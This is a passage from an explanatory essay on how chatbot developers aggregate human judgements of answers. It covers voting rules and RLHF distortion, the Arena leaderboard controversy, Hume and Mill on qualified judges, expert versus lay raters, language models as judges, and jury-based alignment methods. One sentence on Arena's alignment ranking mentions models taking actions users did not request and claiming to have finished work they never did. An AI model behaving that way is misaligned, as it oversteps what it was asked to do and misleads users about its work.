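Six of the eleven users rank A first, so the majority picks A. A also beats each of the other toasts by six votes to five, which makes it the Copeland winner.

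In a Borda count, each user gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last. C gets 13 points, A gets 12 and B gets 8, so C wins. Bradley–Terry training on the same votes would give C a score of about 0.62, A about 0.50 and B zero. Those scores imply that C beats A 53% of the time, but A wins that comparison 55% of the time. The model ranks C above A because C beats B by a much wider margin than A does.

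B has the highest average score, 6.5, followed by C with 5.1 and A with 4.5. A, the majority's choice, comes last because six users like it only slightly more than the alternatives, while the other five strongly dislike it.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda tends to choose compromises that no group strongly opposes. C shows the limits of that tendency, since three of the eleven users gave it only 2 out of 10. Borda counts C as their second choice regardless of how low they scored it.

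The average also has a weakness, because it treats one person's 10 as equal to another's. If the three fans of the stapler line give tens freely, B's lead may reflect how they use the scale more than how much they enjoyed the joke. Votes avoid this problem because they don't measure strength of feeling.

If every user could have their own favourite, the average would rise to 7.8. That is possible with private toasts, provided the system knows what each user likes. If the firm is printing one message on all its retirement cards, the highest average it can achieve is 6.5.

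The Borda result can also depend on which answers are in the comparison. If a copy of A with a comma missing is added, and everyone ranks it just below A, then A now gets 23 points and C gets 18. A wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of the same few answers.

Further training magnifies small differences in score. The idealised version of RLHF multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving an answer by *e*^(*sr*), where *s* sets the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the three toasts start out equally likely and *s* is 1, the trained chatbot gives C 41% of the time, A 37% and B 22%. If *s* is 10, the figures are 78%, 22% and 0.2%, so the chatbot almost never gives B, the toast with the highest average score.

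### How much satisfaction votes can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large such losses can get. It divides the highest average satisfaction any single way of answering could achieve by the average a training method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations of users. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. For the eleven users, the ratio is about 1.5 if the chatbot gives everyone A and 1.3 if it gives everyone C.

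The users in their model do not always vote for the answer they like better. Each has a satisfaction *u* between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses *x* over *y* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))

where β measures how decisive people are. When β is 5, somebody who gets 0.1 more from one answer chooses it 62% of the time, and somebody who gets 0.9 more chooses it 99% of the time. Hesitation therefore reveals something about strength of feeling. If the eleven users voted like this, with their scores divided by ten, the stapler line would win 58% of its comparisons with the thank-you and 54% of those with the coffee joke. The majority rule and the Borda count would then both choose B, the toast with the highest average.

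Even so, votes can hide large differences in average satisfaction. Suppose that 20 people in 100 get a satisfaction of 1 from the stapler line and 0 from any other toast, while the remaining 80 get 0 from the stapler line and 0.1 from any other toast. With β at 5, the 20 nearly always vote for the stapler line, but the 80 have such a weak preference that they vote against it only 62% of the time. The stapler line and every other toast therefore each win about half their comparisons, even though average satisfaction is 0.20 with the stapler line and 0.08 with any other toast.

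Gölz and colleagues used a population of this kind to prove a limit. If each user supplies just one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and very close to β/2 when β is large. Their results for particular methods depend on whether the developer limits how far training can move the chatbot from its original behaviour, as developers usually do:

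| Method | Distortion with no limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β when β is large; at most in proportion to β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound, depending on which pairs raters compare |
| Nash learning | About β/2 when β is large | About β/2 when β is large |

RLHF does badly when the trained chatbot has to stay close to the original and most comparisons involve an answer that the original hardly ever gives. Training fits the scores for answers to those comparisons and may rank the other answers wrongly, which are the only ones the chatbot can realistically choose between.

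Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. It trains the chatbot against versions of itself to find a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head votes. If each of three toasts loses to another, as with Anna, Ben and Carla, the chatbot varies its answer. If one toast beats all the others, the chatbot always gives that one. Assuming the eleven users vote as the table ranks the toasts, Nash learning would therefore always give A, which has the lowest average. The method guarantees the best result for the worst possible population, but RLHF can do better for a particular population.

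The bounds assume that satisfaction is comparable between people, that everyone is equally decisive, and that the developer has an unlimited number of comparisons for each request. "Best possible" also means best for a chatbot that treats everyone alike, so for the eleven users it means 6.5, not the 7.8 that separate answers would give. Developers can overcome some of these limits by collecting more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons from each rater can, under certain conditions, reveal differences in taste that one comparison hides, and that the time raters take to decide can show how strongly they feel.

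### Arena, where users rank the models

The best-known system for ranking AI models by popular vote is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the site first rated models with the Elo system used in chess and later switched to Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, whereas simply counting wins would favor models that faced weak ones. It can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them.

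Arena does not choose or train its voters. Anyone can take part, but those who do are people who enjoy comparing chatbots or want free access to them, and they may not resemble the man who wants a deadpan toast. Their advantage over paid annotators is that they judge answers to their own requests, so every vote is an individual judgement, often of usefulness. Arena then pools the votes, so the man's vote and the vote of a student who wants her code fixed both contribute to the same overall ranking.

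Since Arena and RLHF use the same formula, the results on distortion apply to both. The top-ranked model is a Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, the average user could be about β times better off with a lower-ranked model. For some ways of pairing the models, the gap has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues find this concerning because Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

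Singh and colleagues raised more practical objections after studying two million votes on 243 models. They found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Each score depends partly on luck, so the highest of 27 probably overstates how good the model is.

To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. On the Elo scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction, so chance would produce a gap that small. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

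They also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. Each appearance gives a company another real request to train on. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that resembles Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks because it had mostly learned what Arena's voters ask for and like.

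Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and the paper acknowledges this. Arena's organisers replied that they publish a score only for the version a company releases, so companies can't just report their highest test result. The software developer Simon Willison thought this did not address the problem, since a company can still test dozens of versions and release the one that scored best.

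In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (Arena's name at the time) also disputed some of the figures. It said that open models, which anyone can download, made up 40.9% of the site, not 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues report that 8.9% of the data went to fully open-source models, and list another 29.7% separately for models that publish only their trained parameters. Together these come to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

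The organisers had a better case against the claim that private testing can add 100 points to a score. That number came from a simulation, and the paper reports it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The live experiments compared only two versions at a time and found gaps of 17 and 38 points. These gaps support the complaint about picking winners, but not the 100-point figure. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the organisers were considering some of the paper's recommendations, including a fairer way of choosing which models to show.

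Staff at Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so competes with Arena for business, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. They complained that voters preferred impressive-looking answers to correct ones. That complaint is fair for answers with factual errors, if the staff checked the facts properly. For a toast, the disagreement would show only that Surge's staff and Arena's visitors have different tastes.

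The dispute supports part of the practical argument for a common standard. Singh and colleagues could examine Arena because it had published many of its votes, whereas few outsiders can examine the reward model inside a commercial chatbot. But the dispute also exposes a weakness, because companies can aim at any shared standard, and a high Arena ranking was valuable enough for them to try.

Arena's value has since risen, to $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that the company was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Some of its customers are companies it ranks, which gives outsiders a further reason to want access to the votes.

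Visitors still vote on Arena's site, but Arena now also measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out tasks, and it has added a ranking for alignment. According to Yang (2026) in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, that ranking counts actions the user didn't ask for, statements credited to the wrong source, and claims to have finished work that the model never did, none of which depends on whether the user liked the answer.

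## The case for qualified judges

When Surge AI's staff rejected half of the Arena votes they reviewed, they assumed that a careful reader's verdict should count for more than a casual visitor's. On that view, whoever judges well should decide whether an answer is good, and neither asking the question nor belonging to the majority is a qualification by itself. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what judging well consists of and how an outsider could recognise it.

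### The key in the wine cask

The classic case for qualified judges is Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume begins with the great variety of people's tastes and the proverb that there is no disputing about them. The reasoning behind the proverb is that a feeling is not a claim about the world, so people can have different feelings about one poem without any of them being mistaken. Hume observes that people apply the proverb only when two works are close in merit. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who called a molehill as high as Tenerife.

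To explain how one person's taste can be better than another's, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen try wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The company laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. If nobody had emptied the cask, their palates would have been just as good, but they could not have proved it. Each also noticed only one of the two tastes, which is a reason to ask more than one judge.

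Hume thought general principles could show that a critic is right, as the key did for the wine tasters. Suppose a reader can't see that a line is overwritten. A critic can show him the same fault in a cruder passage that he already dislikes, then point to it in the disputed line. If he still can't see it, he has to conclude that his own perception is lacking.

Hume called this fineness of perception delicacy. It is one of five marks of a true judge:

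- Delicacy, which lets the judge notice small qualities, even when they are mixed with others.
- Practice in the particular art, including more than one reading of the work itself, because a first reading is hurried and showy writing soon palls.
- Comparison with other works of different kinds and merit.
- Freedom from prejudice, including friendship or rivalry with the author and the habits of the judge's own time and country.
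- Good sense, which lets the judge see how the parts fit together and whether they serve the work's purpose.

Few people have all five. When those who do agree, Hume wrote, their "joint verdict" is the true standard of taste.

Some of the marks count against the eighty raters. A speech is written for a particular audience, and Hume required a critic from outside that audience to take up its position before judging the speech. The raters had little chance of doing so, because they read the stapler line on a screen and knew nothing about the accounts department. A qualified judge would want to know what Ruth is like and what her colleagues laugh at. The user could explain this, so Hume's judge needs his knowledge, though not necessarily his taste.

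Hume also thought that no standard could settle some disagreements. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One person prefers tenderness and another raillery, and people choose a favourite author as they choose a friend, for a similar temperament. He called such preferences "innocent and unavoidable". He added that comedy does not transfer easily between countries or periods. The choice between a deadpan toast and a warm one seems very much like a preference of this kind. If so, true judges could tell a good deadpan line from a feeble one, and a graceful thank-you from a stale one, but they could not tell the man which kind of toast to prefer.

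### Mill's competent judges

Mill defended the individual's choices in *On Liberty*, but he also believed in qualified judges. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he wrote that, quantity aside, the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. If those people differ, the majority among them decides, and "there can be no appeal". He argued that nobody has any other way to compare pleasures, or even to tell which of two pains is sharper.

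This is a majority vote limited to competent raters, and the limit can change the result. Suppose that only 30 of the 100 raters have heard both deadpan and sentimental toasts at real parties, and that 17 of those 30 are among the 20 who chose the stapler line. The stapler line then loses 80 to 20 among all raters but wins 17 to 13 among the competent ones.

Experience is easier to check than delicacy, since a developer can ask raters what they have heard or read. But Mill also required judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, which is harder to verify. He admitted that many people who know the higher pleasures drift towards lower ones as they age, but replied that they had already lost the capacity for the higher kind, which dies easily without use. That may be true of some of them, but as a general reply it protects the theory from any evidence, because anyone who prefers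 the lower pleasure is disqualified as a judge.

The two books are consistent because Mill explains in *Utilitarianism* how to find out which pleasure is better, and in *On Liberty* who may choose. Even if competent judges established that deadpan toasts give more lasting enjoyment, the man would still be free to thank Ruth for thirty-one years of hard work.

### Who chooses the judges?

A standard is empty if it defines good works as the ones good judges like and good judges as the people who like good works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* reports that earlier commentators read Hume as arguing in this circle. More recent ones mostly follow the philosopher Peter Kivy, who thought Hume's five marks of a good judge avoid the circle but lead to a regress. Deciding whether a critic is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons seems to take another good judge.

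Hume called the question of how to recognize qualified judges embarrassing. He answered that whether a person has good sense or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence like any other. This seems right for some of the marks of a good judge. A developer could even copy Hume's wine cask example by weakening one paragraph of a good writer's story and seeing which readers notice. That would test delicacy without asking whether the readers have approved taste. But it works only for faults that the developer already knows to be faults, and people often haven't yet agreed on the merits of an unconventional answer.

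Hume's other safeguard was time. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. One of Hume's own examples shows how much a confident judge may need this check. He thought ranking John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as ranking Ogilby equal to Milton. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is still in print and widely known, while few people outside universities now read Addison. No one will still be reading a chatbot's toast after two weeks, so its judges lack the best evidence that they are right.

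### Why an ordinary person should care

Suppose a developer does find such judges, and they dislike the stapler line. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson thought the real problem with Hume's theory was explaining why someone who isn't an ideal critic, and is happy with what he likes, should care what ideal critics enjoy.

*Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) summarises Levinson's answer. Ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate the masterpieces that have stood the test of time, and a work's value lies in its capacity to give them experiences that are rewarding in themselves. Other people can therefore use these critics' preferences to find the greater rewards, and anyone who wants those rewards has a reason to train his taste in the same direction. This is a good reason to read Shakespeare with a teacher, but it has little bearing on the man with the toast, who wants a line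 for a card and has not asked for help improving his taste.

Levinson also worried that if ideal critics share their preferences, people become more alike as they approach the ideal, and so lose part of what makes them who they are. He suggested that perfected critics would still have reached their taste by different routes, could have favourites among works of equal value, and would experience the same works differently. Riggle finds all three replies weak. Levinson defined an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, and neither a person's history nor the feel of an experience is a preference. Favourites among equals are preferences, but Levinson needs to show that they are deep enough to make someone a distinct person. Riggle also doubts that the worry refutes the ideal, because a person might have practical reasons to keep an individual taste even if purely aesthetic reasons favoured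 the critics' taste.

The worry is more concrete for a chatbot, because a developer who trained it on one panel's verdicts would spread that panel's taste to millions of people at once. The philosopher Stephanie Ross offers a partial remedy in her book *Two Thumbs Up*. According to a review in PopMatters, she argues that a critic has to suit the person who wants advice, much as an artwork has to suit the critic. Most people already follow reviewers who seem to care about the same things they do. The man could look for a judge who has a dry sense of humour and has been to many office parties, and get expert advice on how to achieve what he already wants.

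### Taste as a class marker

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted that refined taste was mainly a skill. In *Distinction* (1979), which drew on a survey of about 1,200 people in France in the 1960s, he found that preferences in music, painting, food and furniture followed education and class background. He argued that people absorb at home and at school what they are supposed to admire, and that displaying the right taste sets them apart from people of lower social standing. If he was right, experts may agree because they had similar upbringings and schooling.

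Hume could reply that class loyalty is a prejudice, which disqualifies a true judge, but a prejudice that all the judges share is very hard for them to see. Hume himself used "a peasant or Indian" as his example of someone with untrained taste. Ten critics from the same kind of school may also repeat the same error, like voters who copy one another.

Still, a taste inherited from family or class can detect something real. Sancho says a palate for wine runs in his family, and his kinsmen were right about the key in the cask. Bourdieu's evidence is a reason to recruit judges from different backgrounds and to publish who they are. It would defeat the case for experts only if their judgements tracked class and nothing else, which a survey of preferences can't establish.

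### How psychologists use expert judges

Creativity researchers needed a way to use qualified judges without first settling these arguments. Teresa Amabile published one in 1982, the Consensual Assessment Technique. It treats a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, describe how to apply it:

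1. The researcher gives people an open-ended task that needs little special skill, such as making a collage or writing a short poem.
2. The researcher recruits judges who know this kind of work well enough to have formed their own sense of what is creative. They need not be able to produce it themselves.
3. Each judge works alone, with no training, no list of criteria and no contact with the others.
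4. The judges rate the products against one another instead of against the greatest works in the field, and each sees them in a different random order.
5. If the task is new, the judges also rate technical skill and perhaps beauty, so that the researcher can check whether "creative" means anything more than "well made".
6. The researcher calculates how far the judges agree.

The ban on training matters most. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries describe the technique as neutral about criteria and accepting that judgements of creativity are subjective. When people who have never conferred rank forty collages in much the same order, they must be responding to something in the collages or in their shared culture. The annotators in *Beyond Correctness* might have agreed partly because they had all taken the same eight hours of training.

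Amabile and her co-workers first spoke of "experts" and later relaxed the term to mean people familiar with the field. Children and adults from many backgrounds can rate collages very consistently, but judging work in physics requires a much narrower group. The appropriate observers for a retirement toast may be people who have attended many retirement parties, and a prize-winning poet might be a poor choice.

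### How far novices agree with experts

There is no need to pay experts if ordinary readers reach the same verdicts. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether they do, using 205 very short science-fiction poems that students had about ten minutes to write. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated each poem's creativity from 1 to 6.

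The correlation between the students' and the poets' average ratings was 0.22, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The students' ratings account for only about 5% of the variation in the poets' ratings.

The students also agreed less with one another. Researchers measure agreement with a coefficient called alpha, which is near 1 when a fresh panel of the same kind would produce almost the same averages. It depends on the number of judges, *k*, and on the average correlation between two of them, *c*:

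*alpha* = *kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

The ten poets had an alpha of 0.83, which implies that *c* was about 0.33. The students' alpha was higher, at 0.94, but only because there were 106 of them. Their *c* was about 0.12, so ten students would have had an alpha of 0.58.

The 106 students together gave a very stable answer, more stable than the poets', but a different one. Another thousand students would have made it more stable but no closer to the poets' answer. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that the students had a shared standard of their own, and compared them to the voters for the People's Choice Awards, who are better judges for a studio to consult about ticket sales than about winning an Oscar.

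There are reasons to be somewhat cautious about the students' ratings. The researchers told raters to spread the poems roughly evenly over the six levels, which would give an average of 3.5, but the students' average was 4.47 and the poets' was 3.09. One poem has a published student average of 6.88, above the top of the scale, perhaps because of how the researchers filled in missing ratings. Students who rate 205 poems for course credit may also stop paying attention.

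The gap was much smaller for stories. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) had ten writers and 106 students rate 203 stories, again written in ten minutes, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.71. Ten students would still have been far less consistent than ten writers (an alpha of 0.53 against 0.92). The researchers suggested that more people read fiction than poetry, so more of them have the practice that Hume required. They still thought 0.71 was too low for students to replace experts and wanted a correlation of about 0.90.

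That benchmark assumes the experts are right. The technique can show that judges agree, but the claim that they are measuring creativity depends on their expertise, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledged that a consistent panel can share a bias. When students and poets disagree, the technique by definition treats the difference as the students' error.

Novices may also learn from experts' ratings. The 2009 paper describes an experiment by Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran in which five people with psychology backgrounds looked at drawings that artists had already rated, then rated twenty others. Their scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of five artists. The study was tiny, but it suggests that on a narrow task, a few expert ratings can bring novices' judgments close to those of experts.

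### Expert and lay readers of machine writing

Those poems and stories were all by people. An early experiment with machine poetry is now mainly of historical interest because it used ChatGPT 3.5. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, mixed with machine imitations. The participants correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the imitations higher overall. The researchers thought that readers liked the machine poems because they were easier to understand. Most participants seldom read poetry, and no panel of poets rated the poems, so the experiment shows what lay readers liked but not whether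 experts would have disagreed.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the judgements of expert and lay readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Three chatbots and writers from leading creative writing programmes each imitated the style of 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 159 readers, some with the same kind of training as the writers and some without, chose between pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. When the chatbots worked from instructions and examples, the expert readers preferred the human writing for quality by odds of almost eight to one, while the lay readers' choices were mixed.

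The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. After this training, the experts preferred ChatGPT's passages, by odds of about eight to one for faithfulness to the author's style and nearly two to one for quality. The lay readers' preferences shifted in the same direction. Software that detects machine writing flagged 97% of the earlier passages but only 3% of the new ones.

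Because the experts reversed their first verdict, simple hostility to machines is unlikely to explain it. As with the wine cask, trained readers seem to have noticed a fault that others missed, and they changed their minds once it was gone. A developer who had asked only lay readers would have had much weaker evidence of the fault. But the task was literary imitation, where people with literary training have an obvious advantage. They would have less of an advantage in judging a toast for forty accountants.

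### Can a language model be the judge?

Expert readers are slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model to judge. In principle, models meet two of Hume's requirements better than any person could, because they have processed more writing than anyone can read and can compare a toast with thousands of others. Their verdicts may still differ from people's, a question that *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines with six models.

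The researchers first asked the models how much each of 26 features, all of which earlier research had found people use, matters to a product's creativity. On average, the models rated 17 above the middle of the scale, but only 11 clearly above it. They gave the most weight to novelty and the least to a product's surroundings, such as its brand or whether it is fashionable. Usefulness came well behind novelty, and that gap matters for a toast, which has to work for the people in the room.

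The researchers then collected 1,103 ideas from 293 people for two business problems and a water-saving task. Three trained people and all six models rated every idea. The correlation between the models' average rating and the trained people's was 0.50, and the correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52.

The best single model did almost as well as another person could be expected to do. The three raters did not agree closely with one another, and their level of agreement implies that a fourth rater of the same kind would correlate at about 0.57 with their average. Six more people, averaged together, should have reached about 0.77, because their individual quirks would partly cancel out. The six models together did no better than the best of them alone, which suggests that they largely share the same errors. A panel of models therefore offers much less protection against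 error than a panel of people of the same size.

In the last experiment, 1,195 people and the six models rated products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some descriptions included an extra sentence about the product's surroundings. Such a sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average, and a sentence about fashionability raised them by 0.33. The models' ratings barely changed. This is a difference from human judgement, as Lyu and colleagues say, but Hume would count it partly in the models' favour, because a critic who rates a gadget higher for being fashionable is judging more than the gadget itself. None of the added sentences described a particular user or audience, so the experiment does not show that models would also ignore the context a toast depends on, such as Ruth's dislike of sentimental cards.

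All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and several were small, cheap versions, so current models may well do better. The three human raters were trained, but Lyu and colleagues do not describe them as experts in business or water conservation. The study therefore shows how closely models can match trained raters, but not how closely they can match the sort of judge Hume had in mind.

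## Proposals that divide the decision

A user who asks for a toast knows the person it is for, earlier users' votes show what most people like, and an experienced reader notices a stale phrase. A developer can divide the decision instead of giving it all to one of them. The user can control some features of an answer while the developer fixes others, or each kind of judge can have a set share of the vote.

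### Limits on what the user controls

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) is an early proposal of this kind, published a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It warns that pooled ratings can give a few paid raters control over everyone's chatbot. In one project it cites, roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the feedback. It also warns that a chatbot that adopted each user's values without limit would write racist abuse for anyone who wanted it.

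They therefore proposed three tiers of rules. In the first, the company that provides the model blocks content that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence. In the second, that company, or another that builds a product on the model, adds its own restrictions and requirements, such as a house style or a rule that answers about legalising cannabis must present several views. In the third, the user decides everything else. No tier can override the one above it, so the man can have a rude chatbot at home, but not at work if his employer's version forbids rudeness.

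Gârbacea, whose case for personalisation depends on limits like these, divides the decision by the features of an answer, not by who decides. Length, format, technical level, style and tone may follow the user's preferences, while accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone. Sensitive topics, emotionally charged situations and vulnerable users are in between, and there the system may adapt only if users can see and correct what it has inferred about them. The test, which is close to Mill's, is whether the effects fall mainly on the user or on other people.

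The stapler line shows how hard the sorting can be. Its tone is for the man to decide, but a retirement can be an emotional occasion, and if Ruth heard the line as a sneer, it would hurt someone other than the user. The line could belong in any of Gârbacea's categories, depending on facts about Ruth that only the man knows.

Accuracy rules can also block harmless jokes. A toast claiming that Ruth joined the firm under Queen Victoria would be false, but no guest would believe it. A filter that checked each sentence against the record would delete the joke, so a sensible accuracy rule has to be based on what listeners will believe. Limits on insults and errors will affect unconventional answers more often than conventional ones, because a warm thank-you rarely looks like an insult or a mistake.

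Someone also has to set the limits. Kirk and colleagues concede that they have no principle for deciding what belongs in each tier, beyond putting illegal content in the first. Companies would therefore set most of the limits, and one that disliked dark humour could ban it in the second tier and call the ban a safety measure. Gârbacea replies that people with different values live under common laws, and that open deliberation and a right to challenge the result could make limits on chatbots legitimate in the same way. This is a good reply for hate speech, which legislatures and courts have argued about for decades, but it is weaker for jokes, because no comparable public process exists for deciding which ones are acceptable.

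### Juries that the designer chooses

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a system's designer state whose judgement counts and in what proportion. The researchers tested the method on toxic comments, using 107,620 social media posts, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4. The raters also reported their gender, race and politics. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters of the same post disagreed 36% of the time. Ordinary training settles such disagreements in favour of the largest group.

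A learned jury works in three steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would rate a new comment, from its wording, the rater's earlier ratings and the groups the rater belongs to.
2. The designer fills twelve seats by description, for example six women and six men. Some seats can depend on the case, so that a comment about women's rights brings more women onto the jury.
3. The program draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median result.

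The predictions missed individual raters' scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that makes one prediction for everybody. A version given only the raters' group memberships missed by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual. This matters for toasts, because age and politics don't reveal a person's sense of humour.

The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed sixteen of the juries. These had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors in the original data, and they reversed about 14% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. The average error for the chosen jurors fell from 1.05 to 0.62, so the method represents them much better. Whether the reversed decisions were improvements depends on whether the moderators chose the right people.

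A developer could use the same method to give jury seats to people who have attended many retirement parties, and so consult something like Hume's judges without paying them to read every line. But if the jurors vote as the hundred raters did, the stapler line passes with seven seats for people who like deadpan humour and fails with five, so the developer decides the outcome when allocating the seats.

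Gordon and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and a company could blame the jury for a decision the company had arranged. They answer that ordinary training also has a jury, made up of whoever labeled the data, and that hardly anyone knows who is on it. They want companies to publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try others. Their program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. This is a strong argument for openness, but not for any particular jury. For private answers, a simpler solution is to let the user choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues suggest, for example, that an amateur designing a poster could pick jurors from a particular artistic school.

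Designers make a similar choice when they decide whom to ask. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) let a language model guess most people's preferences and collect a limited number of human answers where the guesses are poor or the designer prioritizes certain people. A teaching assistant, for example, might give extra weight to students who prefer guiding questions to short answers. In tests on synthetic user profiles, human answers for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training on guesses alone and training on everyone's true preferences.

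### Simulated jurors who vote on answers

Gordon's juries label comments that people wrote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses simulated jurors to choose what a chatbot says. The chatbot writes several candidate answers, a model of each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

To keep the jurors cheap, Freedman describes each one by a few weights on scales that all jurors share:

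*juror's score* = *weight*₁ × *scale*₁ + *weight*₂ × *scale*₂ + …

For toasts, the scales might be warmth and wit. Suppose the stapler line rates −1 for warmth and 2 for wit, and the thank-you rates 2 for warmth and 0 for wit. A juror with weights of 0.3 for warmth and 0.8 for wit gives the stapler line 1.3 and the thank-you 0.6. A juror with those weights swapped gives them −0.2 and 1.6. The developer learns the scales once from a large set of comparisons, then needs only a set of weights for each new juror. Freedman estimated some of these sets from 20 comparisons each.

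Because jurors are cheap to recruit, replacing them as values change is practical. Suppose a developer recruits a group every year and keeps the latest ω groups, while the population's values move by at most δ a year. The groups range from 0 to ω − 1 years old, with an average age of (ω − 1)/2 years, so ageing makes the jury's values lag the public's by at most (ω − 1)δ/2. With five groups, the maximum lag is 2δ, or two years' change. Keeping fewer groups makes the jury more current, but also smaller and therefore less representative.

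Freedman tested the idea on invented jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and assigned each century a mixture of moral outlooks by hand. Juries of 30 chose among ten answers to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman counted every vote by first choices, by Borda count, by the Copeland rule, and by instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. The four rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, and in one of three when the centuries were mixed. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose one answer by first choices and instant runoff and a different one by Borda count and the Copeland rule.

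The twelve cases illustrate that the voting rule matters most when the jurors differ most, which is also when a developer has the best reason to hold a vote. But twelve cases with made-up jurors can't show how often the rule matters in practice. Freedman favours instant runoff because, unlike the Borda count, it picks the same winner when somebody adds a near-copy of an answer.

A jury can choose only among the answers it gets. If training has made lines like the stapler joke very rare, twelve jurors who love deadpan humor will have to pick the least sentimental thank-you. Freedman wants the candidate answers to be diverse but leaves how best to do that to later work.

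Freedman also warns that an unrepresentative system could look democratic. The outcome depends on the choice of jurors, the questions used to reveal their preferences and the voting rule, and the people whom the simulated jurors represent never see the answers they supposedly voted for. Because the rankings and the rule are explicit, an auditor can trace how each juror voted and recount the votes by another method, but this is a safeguard only if someone carries out the audit.

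### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everybody only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it, a method known as bridging. No one can choose a jury of raters, and neither the author of the post nor the company can veto a note.

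Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the method as a formula for predicting each rating:

*predicted rating* = *overall mean* + *rater term* + *note term* + *rater viewpoint* × *note viewpoint*

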